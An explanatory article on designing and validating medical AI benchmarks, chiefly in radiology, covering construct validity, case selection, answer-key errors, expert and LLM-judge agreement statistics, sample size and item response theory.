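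Training for the task still helped. RadQA-DPO, a model with about 3 billion parameters that other researchers tuned on this dataset, reached an F1 score of 0.775, higher than all 13 general-purpose models. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is within the margin of error, and the scoring methods differed slightly.

### Knowledge of one manufacturer's scanner

Radiology staff also need to know how to operate their scanners. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tests this with 1,365 questions on MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners, drawn from textbooks, GE manuals and course materials. Five models answered between 93.2% and 97.1% of the questions correctly when given four options to choose from. Radau then removed the options and had another language model mark the free-text answers. These are the results for GPT-5.4, which scored highest of the five with options.

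| Subject | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue relaxation and contrast (basic MRI physics) | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| Safety | 98.6% | 69.0% |
| General knowledge of GE systems | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| Operating GE scanners | 94.6% | 29.8% |
| All questions | 97.1% | 60.3% |

Some drop is inevitable when the answer options are removed, because a question can be vague without them. But GPT-5.4's physics score barely changed, while its score for operating GE scanners fell by 65 points. It seems to have learned the physics, which textbooks cover, and to have recognised many of the GE answers without being able to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once called a technique for speeding up scans GRAPPA, when GE's term is ARC. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 98.6% to 34.5% on safety, so a department that trusted the multiple-choice score would have badly overrated the model.

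The scores with options are also too high because a model could have done well by picking the longest option. In 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions, the correct option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. The scores without options are probably slightly too low, since the marking model was stricter than a human on 13 of the 14 answers where the two disagreed.

Radau wrote and checked the questions alone and did not test any people, so nobody knows how well an experienced MRI technologist would do without the manual. The models had no manual either. A department with GE scanners could repeat the test with questions about its own scanning protocols and give the models the manuals, which is closer to how it would use a model.

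## Building a domain benchmark: tasks, cases and correct answers

One person wrote and checked the whole MRI test. A hospital building a test closer to its own work would want to involve more people. It would have to decide, in order, what the test is for, which cases to include, how to establish the correct answers, and who will maintain it. The order matters because careful work on the answers cannot make up for choosing the wrong cases.

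Suppose a radiology department is considering software that analyzes every chest X-ray and moves those with a possible lung nodule to the front of the reading queue.

### Step 1: decide what a high score would permit

Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, advise developers to fix the disease, the type of image, the patients and the kind of hospital before they collect any data. It also helps to write down the decision that the score will settle. The department might write:

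- The software may reorder the queue if it flags at least 90% of the X-rays with a nodule that a CT scan later confirms, and at most 10% of the others.
- A pass does not permit anyone to leave unflagged X-rays unread, or to use the software on children.

These two sentences rule out multiple-choice questions about nodules, because nobody will give the software a list of options in actual use.

Developers of medical benchmarks often start from whatever questions are available and decide afterwards what the score means. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that they should work the other way round. Nobody can measure "medical knowledge" directly, just as nobody can measure depression with a thermometer. Psychologists use a questionnaire for depression, and then collect evidence that it works:

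- **Criterion validity:** the scores agree with an outside result, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Predictive validity is one form of it.
- **Content validity:** the questions cover the whole subject. A study of one well-known depression questionnaire found that it covered six of the nine official criteria well and two partly, and left out agitation.
- **Construct validity in the narrow sense:** the scores rise and fall with the ability itself, so they agree with other measures of the same ability and not with measures of unrelated ones.

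In modern testing theory, all of this is evidence about whether a particular interpretation of the score is justified. Alaa and colleagues want developers to collect this evidence before anyone uses a benchmark to compare models.

They tried it on MedQA. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes from a large academic hospital in which a doctor's plan for a real patient included the same drug or diagnosis. Seven models then answered both the questions and the matching cases. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their figures that assumes every question counts equally.

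| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases whose question it got right | Real cases whose question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

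Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the real cases. Spearman's rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.04, so a model's rank on MedQA did not predict its rank on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues also conclude that answering a question correctly hardly improves a model's chances on the matching patients, because the values in the third column are only a little higher than those in the second. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, five of the seven models did much better on patients whose question they had answered correctly. MedQA therefore seems to carry some information about which topics a model knows, but it did not help in choosing a model in this experiment.

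The experiment also has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, so its 28% may be partly due to caution. Two patients who received the same drug can have little else in common. Seven models, all now old, are too few for a firm conclusion about rankings.

Examination questions do have practical advantages. They take little work to assemble, because an examination board has already written them and settled the answers. They also stay the same, so a score from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026. Any laboratory can run them in an afternoon without using patient records, which makes results comparable between laboratories. Alaa and colleagues accept part of this, and expect benchmarks to remain the "most frictionless" way of evaluating new models. As Kim and Yoon's results suggest, such scores are good enough for discarding weak candidates, but they do not justify the department's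 decision about its queue.

Alaa and colleagues propose a compromise in which hospitals would test models on both public benchmarks and their own records. The hospitals would publish only how well the two sets of results agree, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Developers could then choose benchmarks validated by hospitals similar to their customers. This would keep the cheap, comparable public questions and add the missing evidence of how well they match results on real records, although someone would have to pay the hospitals.

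A benchmark can also measure the wrong skill, and sometimes only an experiment shows this. MedCalc-Bench gives a model a description of a patient and asks it to calculate a standard medical score, such as one for the risk of bleeding. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the rules for calculating each score into the prompt. Without any further training, the two models he tested improved from about 52% accuracy to 81–85%. The original test had therefore measured, in large part, whether a model remembered the formulas. A doctor can look those up, so a hospital would learn more from the version that supplies them.

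### Step 2: choose the cases

The department could take every chest X-ray from a given month, or it could pick interesting ones. McKinney and colleagues recommend consecutive cases, because they include the unclear presentations that textbooks leave out. Hand-picked cases, like those in Radiology's Last Exam, are better for telling strong readers apart, since a month of mostly normal X-rays contains few that anyone would get wrong. But hand-picked cases are a poor basis for estimating how often the software will be right in daily use.

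The main reason is the case mix, and in particular how many patients have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves alone. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. If p is the proportion of patients with the disease, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

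Suppose that the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. For every 1,000 X-rays, the results depend on p as follows.

| X-rays with a nodule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The software is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on a collection where half the cases have a nodule can truthfully advertise that nine in ten alarms are correct. At a clinic where 5% of patients have a nodule, about two in three alarms will be false. For nine in ten alarms to be correct at that clinic, the software would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

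Whether 32% is acceptable depends on the decision from step 1. If an alarm only moves an X-ray up the queue, it is worthwhile for the department to read 140 X-rays early, because they include 45 of the 50 nodules. If every alarm leads to a CT scan, 95 people have a scan they did not need. Plain accuracy does not reflect any of this, because when 5% of X-rays show a nodule, software that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

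A balanced collection is still useful, because collecting 50 X-rays with a nodule takes about 1,000 consecutive patients if 5% of patients have one. The department can measure sensitivity and specificity on the balanced collection and then put its own p into the formula. This works only if the X-rays with nodules and those without resemble the department's own. If software finds 95% of large nodules and 60% of small ones, its sensitivity is 88% on a teaching collection in which 80% of the nodules are large. In a clinic where 30% are large, its sensitivity is about 71%, even if the proportion of healthy patients is the same.

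Whether to use cases from one hospital or several also depends on the benchmark's purpose. A department buying software for itself mainly needs cases from its own patients and scanners. A developer who wants other hospitals to trust the result needs cases from other hospitals too. Sourlos and colleagues point out that MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, comes mostly from one emergency department. They cite a study in which chest X-ray software did worse in some patient groups when researchers tested it on patients from a different place and period.

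The NOHARM safety test used real requests from doctors to specialists, which contain gaps and distractions that written vignettes lack. Wu and colleagues then wrote ten variants of each of its 100 cases, changing details that should not have changed the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. Such variants are an easy way to test whether a model depends on incidental wording, but all 1,000 still cover only 100 patients.

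Using real records also puts patients' privacy at risk. Removing names may not be enough, since researchers have reconstructed people's faces from MRI scans of the head, and some images have the patient's details written into the picture. European privacy law restricts sharing, and Sourlos and colleagues add that it usually prevents researchers from asking patients about their race, which makes it harder to check whether software works equally well for patients of all races. One solution is to send the software to each hospital and share only the results. The organisers then cannot inspect the images, so they have to trust each hospital's quality control.

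The last check is that each case contains only what was known when the decision was made. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a test for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which the record already shows that the patient received antibiotics. In the nodule test, a request form that says "follow-up of known nodule" would also give the answer away.

### Step 3: establish the correct answers

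The department now has to find out which X-rays really showed a nodule, and perhaps which nodules were cancer. Four sources could provide the answer.

| Source | What it offers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue from a biopsy | The strongest proof of cancer | Exists only for patients whose doctors were already suspicious |
| Follow-up | Two years without change suggests a harmless nodule | Takes years, and some patients do not come back |
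| A panel of experts | Available for any image | Experts disagree, or all miss the same thing |
| The original report | Already exists and costs nothing | Contains the mistakes of whoever wrote it |

A test that accepts only biopsies as proof would contain nodules that looked suspicious from the start, which are probably easier to spot. A better test would use biopsies for the suspicious nodules and follow-up for the rest, and would record which was used for each case.

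Some original radiology reports contain errors, so they are a risky source of correct answers even though hospitals have millions of them. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark built from senior radiologists' corrections to trainees' reports, puts discrepancies at about 3% to 5% of routine readings, with higher rates in emergency departments. If a test treated every original report as correct, a model that spotted a nodule the radiologist had missed would lose a point for it.

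#### When experts disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two radiologists read the same X-rays, each report a nodule in 10% of them, and agree on 92%. By chance alone, they would both say yes on 1% and both say no on 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, which most researchers would call moderate.

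The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) built a chest X-ray benchmark that shows where agreement is low. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, began with 13,735 X-rays and their reports. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller model sorted them under 12 labels, such as lung nodule and pleural effusion. The team then drew 1,000 X-rays, each with at least one label. For each X-ray, three radiologists from a group of 17 chest radiologists checked the labels against the image.

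Kappa between each radiologist and the majority was between 0.74 and 0.81 for most labels, but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, a broad term for any area where something has replaced the air in the lung. These figures are somewhat inflated because each radiologist's own vote counts towards the majority.

Vague labels may be a bigger problem than rare diseases. *CheXthought* (2026), which collected several readings for each of 22,712 chest X-rays, found low agreement between readers on "Pleural Other" (a kappa of only 0.23). This label lumps together thickening, scarring and calcium deposits around the lung, and readers tended to name the particular problem instead. A clearer definition or separate labels would probably help more than adding radiologists.

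Incomplete cases cause disagreement too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. Doctors split on 22.5% of the cases. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously phrased. For example, if doctors disagreed on 15% of clear cases, they would disagree on about 31% of unclear ones. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Case writers can add missing facts, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest depended on the individual case in ways that none of the study's measures could predict.

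Developers then have to decide how to handle cases on which experts disagree. *Ran Score* (2026) uses a simple rule in which six radiologists label each report without discussion, at least four must agree, and uncertain findings are dropped. This gives clear answers but removes the cases in which a careful model should express uncertainty. Requiring unanimity would remove far more. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists read the 500 X-rays of a public test set. They all agreed that a partly collapsed lung was present in 32 and absent in 200, but at least one dissented on the other 268. Keeping split cases and reporting their scores separately from those for unanimous cases would preserve more information than excluding them under either rule.

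The RSNA team kept an X-ray only if at least two of the three radiologists fully agreed with the suggested labels, which left 381 of the 1,000. From these they chose 200, giving priority to less common findings and to X-rays with several findings. The test is demanding and its answers are trustworthy, but it has no normal X-rays, so it cannot measure how often a model reports a problem in a healthy chest. It also leaves out the 619 X-rays on which most of the radiologists rejected or corrected the labels, some of which were probably the hardest. The team might have been able to keep some of these X-rays, because it had reconstructed a majority list of findings for 681 X-rays from the radiologists' notes.

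The order in which experts see information can also influence their answer. The RSNA radiologists saw the suggested labels from the start, which saves time but may anchor them. Still, they rejected these labels often enough to show that they were not simply approving them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a more careful order. Two specialists reviewed each patient separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and only then looked at the ward's diagnosis.

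#### Delphi panels

When no biopsy or scan can settle the correct answer, researchers often use the Delphi method. Experts rate a list of statements separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and rate the disputed statements again. This keeps the most senior person from deciding for the group, as can happen in a meeting.

İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, tested three models against the consensus of a panel of surgeons. The panel considered 183 items that a study of this surgery might report. An item counted as strong agreement if at least 75% of the surgeons endorsed it. Items with 50% to 75% went to another round, where they needed 66%. Of 77 surgeons, 58 completed all three rounds, and they agreed on 99 items. The thresholds, the choice of surgeons and the loss of a quarter of them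 all affect the outcome, so İyigün and colleagues treat the consensus as documented opinion and do not count a model as wrong for differing from it.

The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71, but they endorsed far too many of them, between 81% and 96%. On 31 items, all three models said yes although fewer than half of the surgeons had. A benchmark made only of the agreed items would have hidden this, since a model that said yes to everything would have got a perfect score. Items on which a panel failed to agree are therefore worth keeping.

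#### Errors in the answer key

Some published medical tests have many wrong answers, and MedCalc-Bench is the best-documented case. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract facts from patients' stories and a program to calculate each score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute all 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. They found that at least 27% of the originals were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused two blood proteins. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. A third question called for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Krohn-Grimberghe separately found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators.

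Ye and colleagues then gave doctors 50 of the most disputed cases. The doctors' own calculations matched the original answers 20% of the time and the recomputed ones 74% of the time. Because the team deliberately chose disputed cases, the 20% match rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The recomputed answers are also not neutral, since five copies of one model can make the same mistake.

The effect on scores is large. On the 887 questions for which Gemini's copies settled on an answer, 286 of the original answers (32%) were suspect. If all of those were wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 68%. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, so their scores would have been hard to distinguish from a perfect model's or from one another. Against the corrected answers they scored 16 to 23 points higher. Training on faulty answers can also make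 models less accurate. Of two identical small models, the one trained on the corrected answers later matched the doctors 52% of the time, and the one trained on the originals 38%.

Medical benchmarks other than MedCalc-Bench also contain errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about patients' hospital records, includes an audit in which an emergency physician rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision. The exact percentages are uncertain because one physician made all 241 ratings, most of which cover the same 120 questions twice. Warner and colleagues had a physician read samples from four popular question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. One MedMCQA question is about the correct angle for a dental blade, but its options are only the letters A, B, C and D. Other questions depend on a missing image. Warner and colleagues give examples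 but no overall error rate, so the size of the problem in those sets remains unknown.

A department can find some errors in its answer key with little effort if a doctor first reviews the cases where the best models all give the same answer and the key differs. Ye and colleagues used much the same principle to focus their doctors' time on the cases where review was most likely to change an answer. This method cannot catch errors that the models and the key share, so the doctor should also check a random sample.

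### Step 4: document the test and keep it alive

If a finished test is public, other people can find its mistakes, but developers can also train on it. Many organisers therefore publish part of the test and keep the rest private. The RSNA released 100 of its X-rays and keeps the other 100 to test models itself. Wu and colleagues also split NOHARM, and to check the split they compared models' scores on the public and private cases, which had a correlation of 0.95. They also deliberately let two models memorise the public cases. Those models did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so cheating would be easy to notice.

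Even a private test can become less reliable if developers submit many models and keep whichever scores best. Sourlos and colleagues suggest limiting the number of attempts or drawing different cases each time. They also cite a study of Kaggle data science competitions that found little sign of this problem, so a limit need not be very strict.

A benchmark also needs version numbers. MedCalc-Bench has had at least two updates since its first release, and a score means little unless the reader knows which answer key produced it. Ye and colleagues think that Anthropic's published results for its January 2026 healthcare launch probably used the original key. They recommend continuing to revise benchmarks, correcting errors, stating assumptions and allowing "unknown" as a correct answer.

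Finally, the owner should decide in advance when to retire the test. Sourlos and colleagues warn that new scanners can make an image collection outdated by the time it appears. Reasonable grounds for retiring the test would be a new guideline that changes the correct answers, replacement of the department's scanners, or scores so close to the level of agreement between experts that further gains mean nothing.

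### How existing benchmarks measure up

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned such advice into a checklist called MedCheck, which has 46 criteria in five groups, from design to long-term governance. They applied it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model first scored each benchmark from its public documents, and then three language-technology researchers with experience of clinical data corrected the scores.

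| Step | Failure | Share of the 56 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Does not follow any formal medical standard, such as disease codes | 50% |
| Task | Leaves safety and fairness out of the design | 45% |
| Cases | Not diverse or representative enough | 66% |
| Cases | Not set in highly realistic clinical situations | 63% |
| Cases | No convincing analysis of how well it covers its subject | 46% |
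| Correct answers | No clear audit or expert review of the data | 55% |
| Scoring | No test of whether the model handles uncertainty | 91% |
| Scoring | No test of whether small changes to the input affect the answer | 89% |
| Scoring | Marks only the final answer and ignores the model's reasoning | 48% |
| Upkeep | Does not deal with contamination | 88% |
| Upkeep | No clear plan for maintenance | 80% |
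| Upkeep | No public channel for feedback | 63% |

Some of these percentages may be too high, because a developer who checked the data carefully but did not document the checks would count as failing. This concern applies less to missing maintenance plans, since an unpublished plan is of little use to anyone else. The scorers were not practising doctors, so their judgments are more reliable on documentation than on clinical realism.

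Only one of MedCheck's 46 criteria concerns whether scores correlate with clinical performance, so a benchmark could satisfy almost all of them without the evidence that Alaa and colleagues consider essential. Some criteria also conflict with each other. MedCheck rewards public access to a benchmark's materials, which all but one of the 56 benchmarks provide, and this is partly why contamination is such a common failure. Chen and colleagues recommend hidden markers to signal that a text should stay out of training data, but unlike holding back part of the test, these depend on developers' cooperation.

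For radiology, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, complain that many new datasets add more images of the same kind. They list what is usually missing:

- rare and severe diseases, with minimum scores for the dangerous ones
- separate results for groups of patients, such as by age or sex
- checks on different scanners, on poor-quality images and again in later years
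- a record of who labelled the images, how experienced they were and how they settled disagreements
- calibration, meaning whether findings that a model calls 80% likely turn out to be present 80% of the time
- earlier scans and other information about the patient
- tests of radiologists and software working together

Their article is an editorial and does not report how many benchmarks fail on each point. Three of its four authors also worked on the RSNA benchmark, so that benchmark is a natural one to check against the list. It does well on rare findings and on documentation. The benchmark's paper gives each radiologist's years of experience, the agreement for each finding, and the patients' ages and sexes, and the dataset records whether all three radiologists or only two approved the labels. With 100 X-rays in each half, though, results for separate groups of patients would be mostly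 noise, and fewer than ten X-rays in the whole set show a hiatal hernia. The labels record a finding as present or absent, so they can be used to check calibration only if the model supplies probabilities. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had little clinical information about the patients.

The RSNA benchmark labels findings on single examinations, so it cannot show whether a model would notice that a nodule is new. The spot on the X-ray of the man with the cough was worrying because his X-ray from three years earlier was clear. A department that wants to test for this would have to collect its own cases, each with the current X-ray, the earlier one and the request form.

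## Checking a benchmark: graders, sample size, leaked questions and shortcuts

A department that has collected its own cases and answers can still get a misleading score. The grader may mark badly, the test may have too few cases, the model may have seen the questions before, or it may find the answers without using the X-ray. Each problem has its own check, which works on both published and home-made benchmarks.

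### Graders

When there are thousands of free-text replies to grade, the grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. To check the judge, at least two clinicians mark a sample of the same replies without seeing its marks or each other's. The department then compares the judge with each clinician, and the clinicians with each other. The second comparison is needed to tell whether 75% agreement between the judge and a clinician is poor or about the best anyone could manage.

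When two doctors judge whether replies meet a criterion, they may agree on some by chance, so the percentage of replies they mark the same way is a poor measure of agreement by itself. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, as it did for the two radiologists looking for nodules.

| | Both say "met" | Both say "not met" | They differ | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
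| Replies meet the criterion about half the time | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Replies nearly always meet it | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the second row, each doctor marks "met" 95 times, so they would agree on about 90% of the replies even if they marked at random in those proportions. An LLM judge that always marks "met" would agree with either doctor on 95 replies, more than the doctors agree with each other. Its kappa would be 0, but a report that gives only percentage agreement would make it look excellent.

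*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) shows the effect in human grading. Ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and pairs of them agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. Percent agreement and kappa differed most for two weak models, which answered correctly less than 17% of the time.

Kappa can also understate agreement. In the second row the doctors rarely disagree, yet their kappa is below zero. Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the share of "met" marks. It gives 0.80 for the first row, the same as kappa, and 0.89 for the second. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, reports both measures for this reason. The table's kappa and AC1 values are rough calculations from the paper's rounded figures for agreement among three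 clinicians.

| Type of criterion | Share of replies that meet it | Clinicians' agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 75% | 75.1% | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 0.92 |

Kappa is lowest for the criteria on which the clinicians agree most. But a high AC1 doesn't show that the clinicians would recognise a rare failure, because the sample contains so few failures. Adding replies that fail the criterion would test this better than either formula.

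#### Ratings that are nearly the same

A similar problem arises when graders use a scale. The clinicians in the NYU study had a very low Krippendorff's alpha, although most of their marks were within one point of each other. An invented example shows how that can happen. Two doctors mark 100 fairly good answers from 1 to 4:

- Both give 4 to 50 answers.
- Both give 3 to 10 answers.
- They differ on 40 answers, with one giving 3 and the other 4, equally often each way.

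The two doctors give the same mark to 60% of the answers, and their marks never differ by more than one point. Each doctor gives a 4 to 70% of the answers, so they would agree on 58% by chance alone, and kappa is 0.05.

Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In its usual form, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and a gap of three counts nine times as much. Here every disagreement is the same size, so weighted kappa is also 0.05. Adding ten terrible answers that both doctors mark 1 raises it to 0.77, although their marks on the first 100 answers are unchanged.

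A low agreement figure can mean that the doctors cannot tell a 3 from a 4, which matters if the benchmark is supposed to rank good models, but it doesn't mean that they would miss a dangerous answer. A developer can also get a high figure by including some obviously bad replies. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether raters' marks are close together, whether the marks distinguish one reply from another, and whether the replies differ enough for anyone to measure either.

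Real studies show both effects. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, two evaluators rated DeepSeek's advice on the type of anaesthesia. Their unweighted kappa was 0.393 and their weighted kappa was 0.627. Across the whole study, only one of 1,903 pairs of ratings combined a 1 with a 5. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical marks to 98.2% of 110 replies on two clinical scales, but weighted kappa was only 0.491. Almost nothing can be concluded from that figure because its 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 1.

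#### How good LLM judges are

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies that used LLM judges for medical work. The studies that compared these judges with human experts look encouraging at first.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

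These medians come from a small part of the literature, and researchers whose judge failed may have been less likely to publish the figure. Some individual results are also less reassuring. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit rules and worst on open-ended tasks such as counselling, where judges are most needed.

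Doctors do not agree closely on such tasks either. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. The case scores calculated from their verdicts differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. One doctor's score on one case is therefore nearly useless for comparing models, and only an average over many cases is useful.

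Replacing a few strict or lenient doctors would not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician doing the marking accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's met or not-met verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the other 81.8%. Physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply asked for missing context (30.0% of cases) and least often about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19.2%).

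Developers often say that their judge agrees with doctors as well as doctors agree with each other. For MedHELM, the evidence is a reliability coefficient of 0.47 for the jury of models and 0.43 for clinicians. The claim doesn't always hold. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* tested five OpenAI models as raters of replies from four chatbots. GPT-4o was the best overall, but it matched the two doctors' agreement with each other on only one chatbot's replies (0.602 against 0.583 for Claude Sonnet 4). For Grok 3's replies, the weighted kappa was 0.714 between the two doctors and 0.415 between GPT-4o and the doctors.

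Even a judge that passes this comparison can rank models wrongly. Random disagreements between doctors mostly cancel out over hundreds of replies, but a judge that gives every long reply a few extra points will favor models that write long replies, however many replies it marks. Feng and colleagues, whose doctors preferred OpenEvidence, found that general-purpose models used as judges often ranked the systems differently from the experts and were overconfident in their grades.

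A judge may also score its own developer's models too highly, which was part of the dispute over HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* therefore reports a second ranking from another grader whenever the judge and a tested model share a developer. If a model falls several places in the second ranking, the department should have doctors mark its replies.

The evidence on juries of several models is mixed. In the review by Li and colleagues, juries were among the judges that agreed most with experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which a jury improved agreement only slightly, and the best single judge reproduced the human ratings for only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge separately for each criterion. A department could then let the judge decide whether a reply mentions a follow-up CT scan, and have a radiologist decide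 whether the advice is safe.

### Number of cases

A model that gets 15 of 50 cases right scores 30%, but with another 50 cases of the same kind it might have got 12 or 19. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true scores that fit the result. Wilson's method, which works well for small tests, includes every true score P that satisfies

(p − P)² ≤ 1.96² × P × (1 − P) / n

where p is the observed score and n is the number of cases. The right-hand side is the square of 1.96 standard errors, which is roughly how far chance moves a score in 95 tests out of 100. For p = 0.30 the results are:

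| Cases | 95% interval for a score of 30% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

GPT-5's score of 30% on the first version of Radiology's Last Exam came from 50 cases, so its true score on such cases could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19% to 44%. (The interval is approximate because the exam gave half marks.) Four times as many cases would make the interval about half as wide. Running the model three times on the same 50 cases evens out its inconsistency between runs, but is not equivalent to testing it on 150 different cases.

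Wilson's method also gives sensible intervals for scores near 0% or 100%. A simpler textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the observed score. For 50 right answers out of 50, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 93% to 100%. Neither method corrects for a bad choice of cases. If a department tests only large nodules, adding more of them will narrow the interval but won't show how well the model does on small ones.

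#### Testing two models on the same cases

Suppose model A gets 75 of 100 cases right and model B gets 65. If they were tested on different cases, the 95% interval for the gap between them would run from −3 to 23 percentage points, so B might be the better model. If they were tested on the same cases, the department can count how often they differed.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 60 | 15 |
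| **A wrong** | 5 | 20 |

The models performed equally on 80 of the cases, so those cases don't help show which is better. On the other 20, A won 15 and B won 5. McNemar's test treats each of these 20 as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. The interval for the gap shrinks to between 1 and 19 points.

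Comparing models case by case helps because they tend to fail on the same hard cases. Readers can't make this comparison between two papers, even if both used the same benchmark, unless both published the models' answers to each case. A department should therefore keep every model's answer to every case, not only the totals.

#### Weighing the questions

A plain percentage treats all questions alike, though some tell strong models from weak ones much better than others. Item response theory, which examination boards use, estimates the properties of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

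1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The table compares an average model (θ = 0) with a strong one (θ = 1) on three invented questions.

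| Question | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Average model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 98% | 99.8% |

Question 1 separates strong models from weak ones well. Question 2 is equally difficult but separates them poorly, perhaps because its wording is vague. Nearly every model gets question 3 right. If one model answers only questions 1 and 3 correctly and another answers only 2 and 3, both score 67%, but the method rates the first model higher.

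When every model answers the same questions, the formula weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. Difficulty matters when models have answered different questions, because the method can then show that 70% on a hard set may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. The method is often described as giving extra credit for hard questions, which is therefore only partly right.

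Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied the method to 71 models and 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, 100 in each of 11 topics. They first removed questions that did not seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, which left 645. They then used the answers of 57 models to estimate the questions' properties. For each remaining model, they estimated its ability from its answers to 80% of the questions and predicted whether it would answer the rest correctly. These predictions were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they kept all 1,100 questions.

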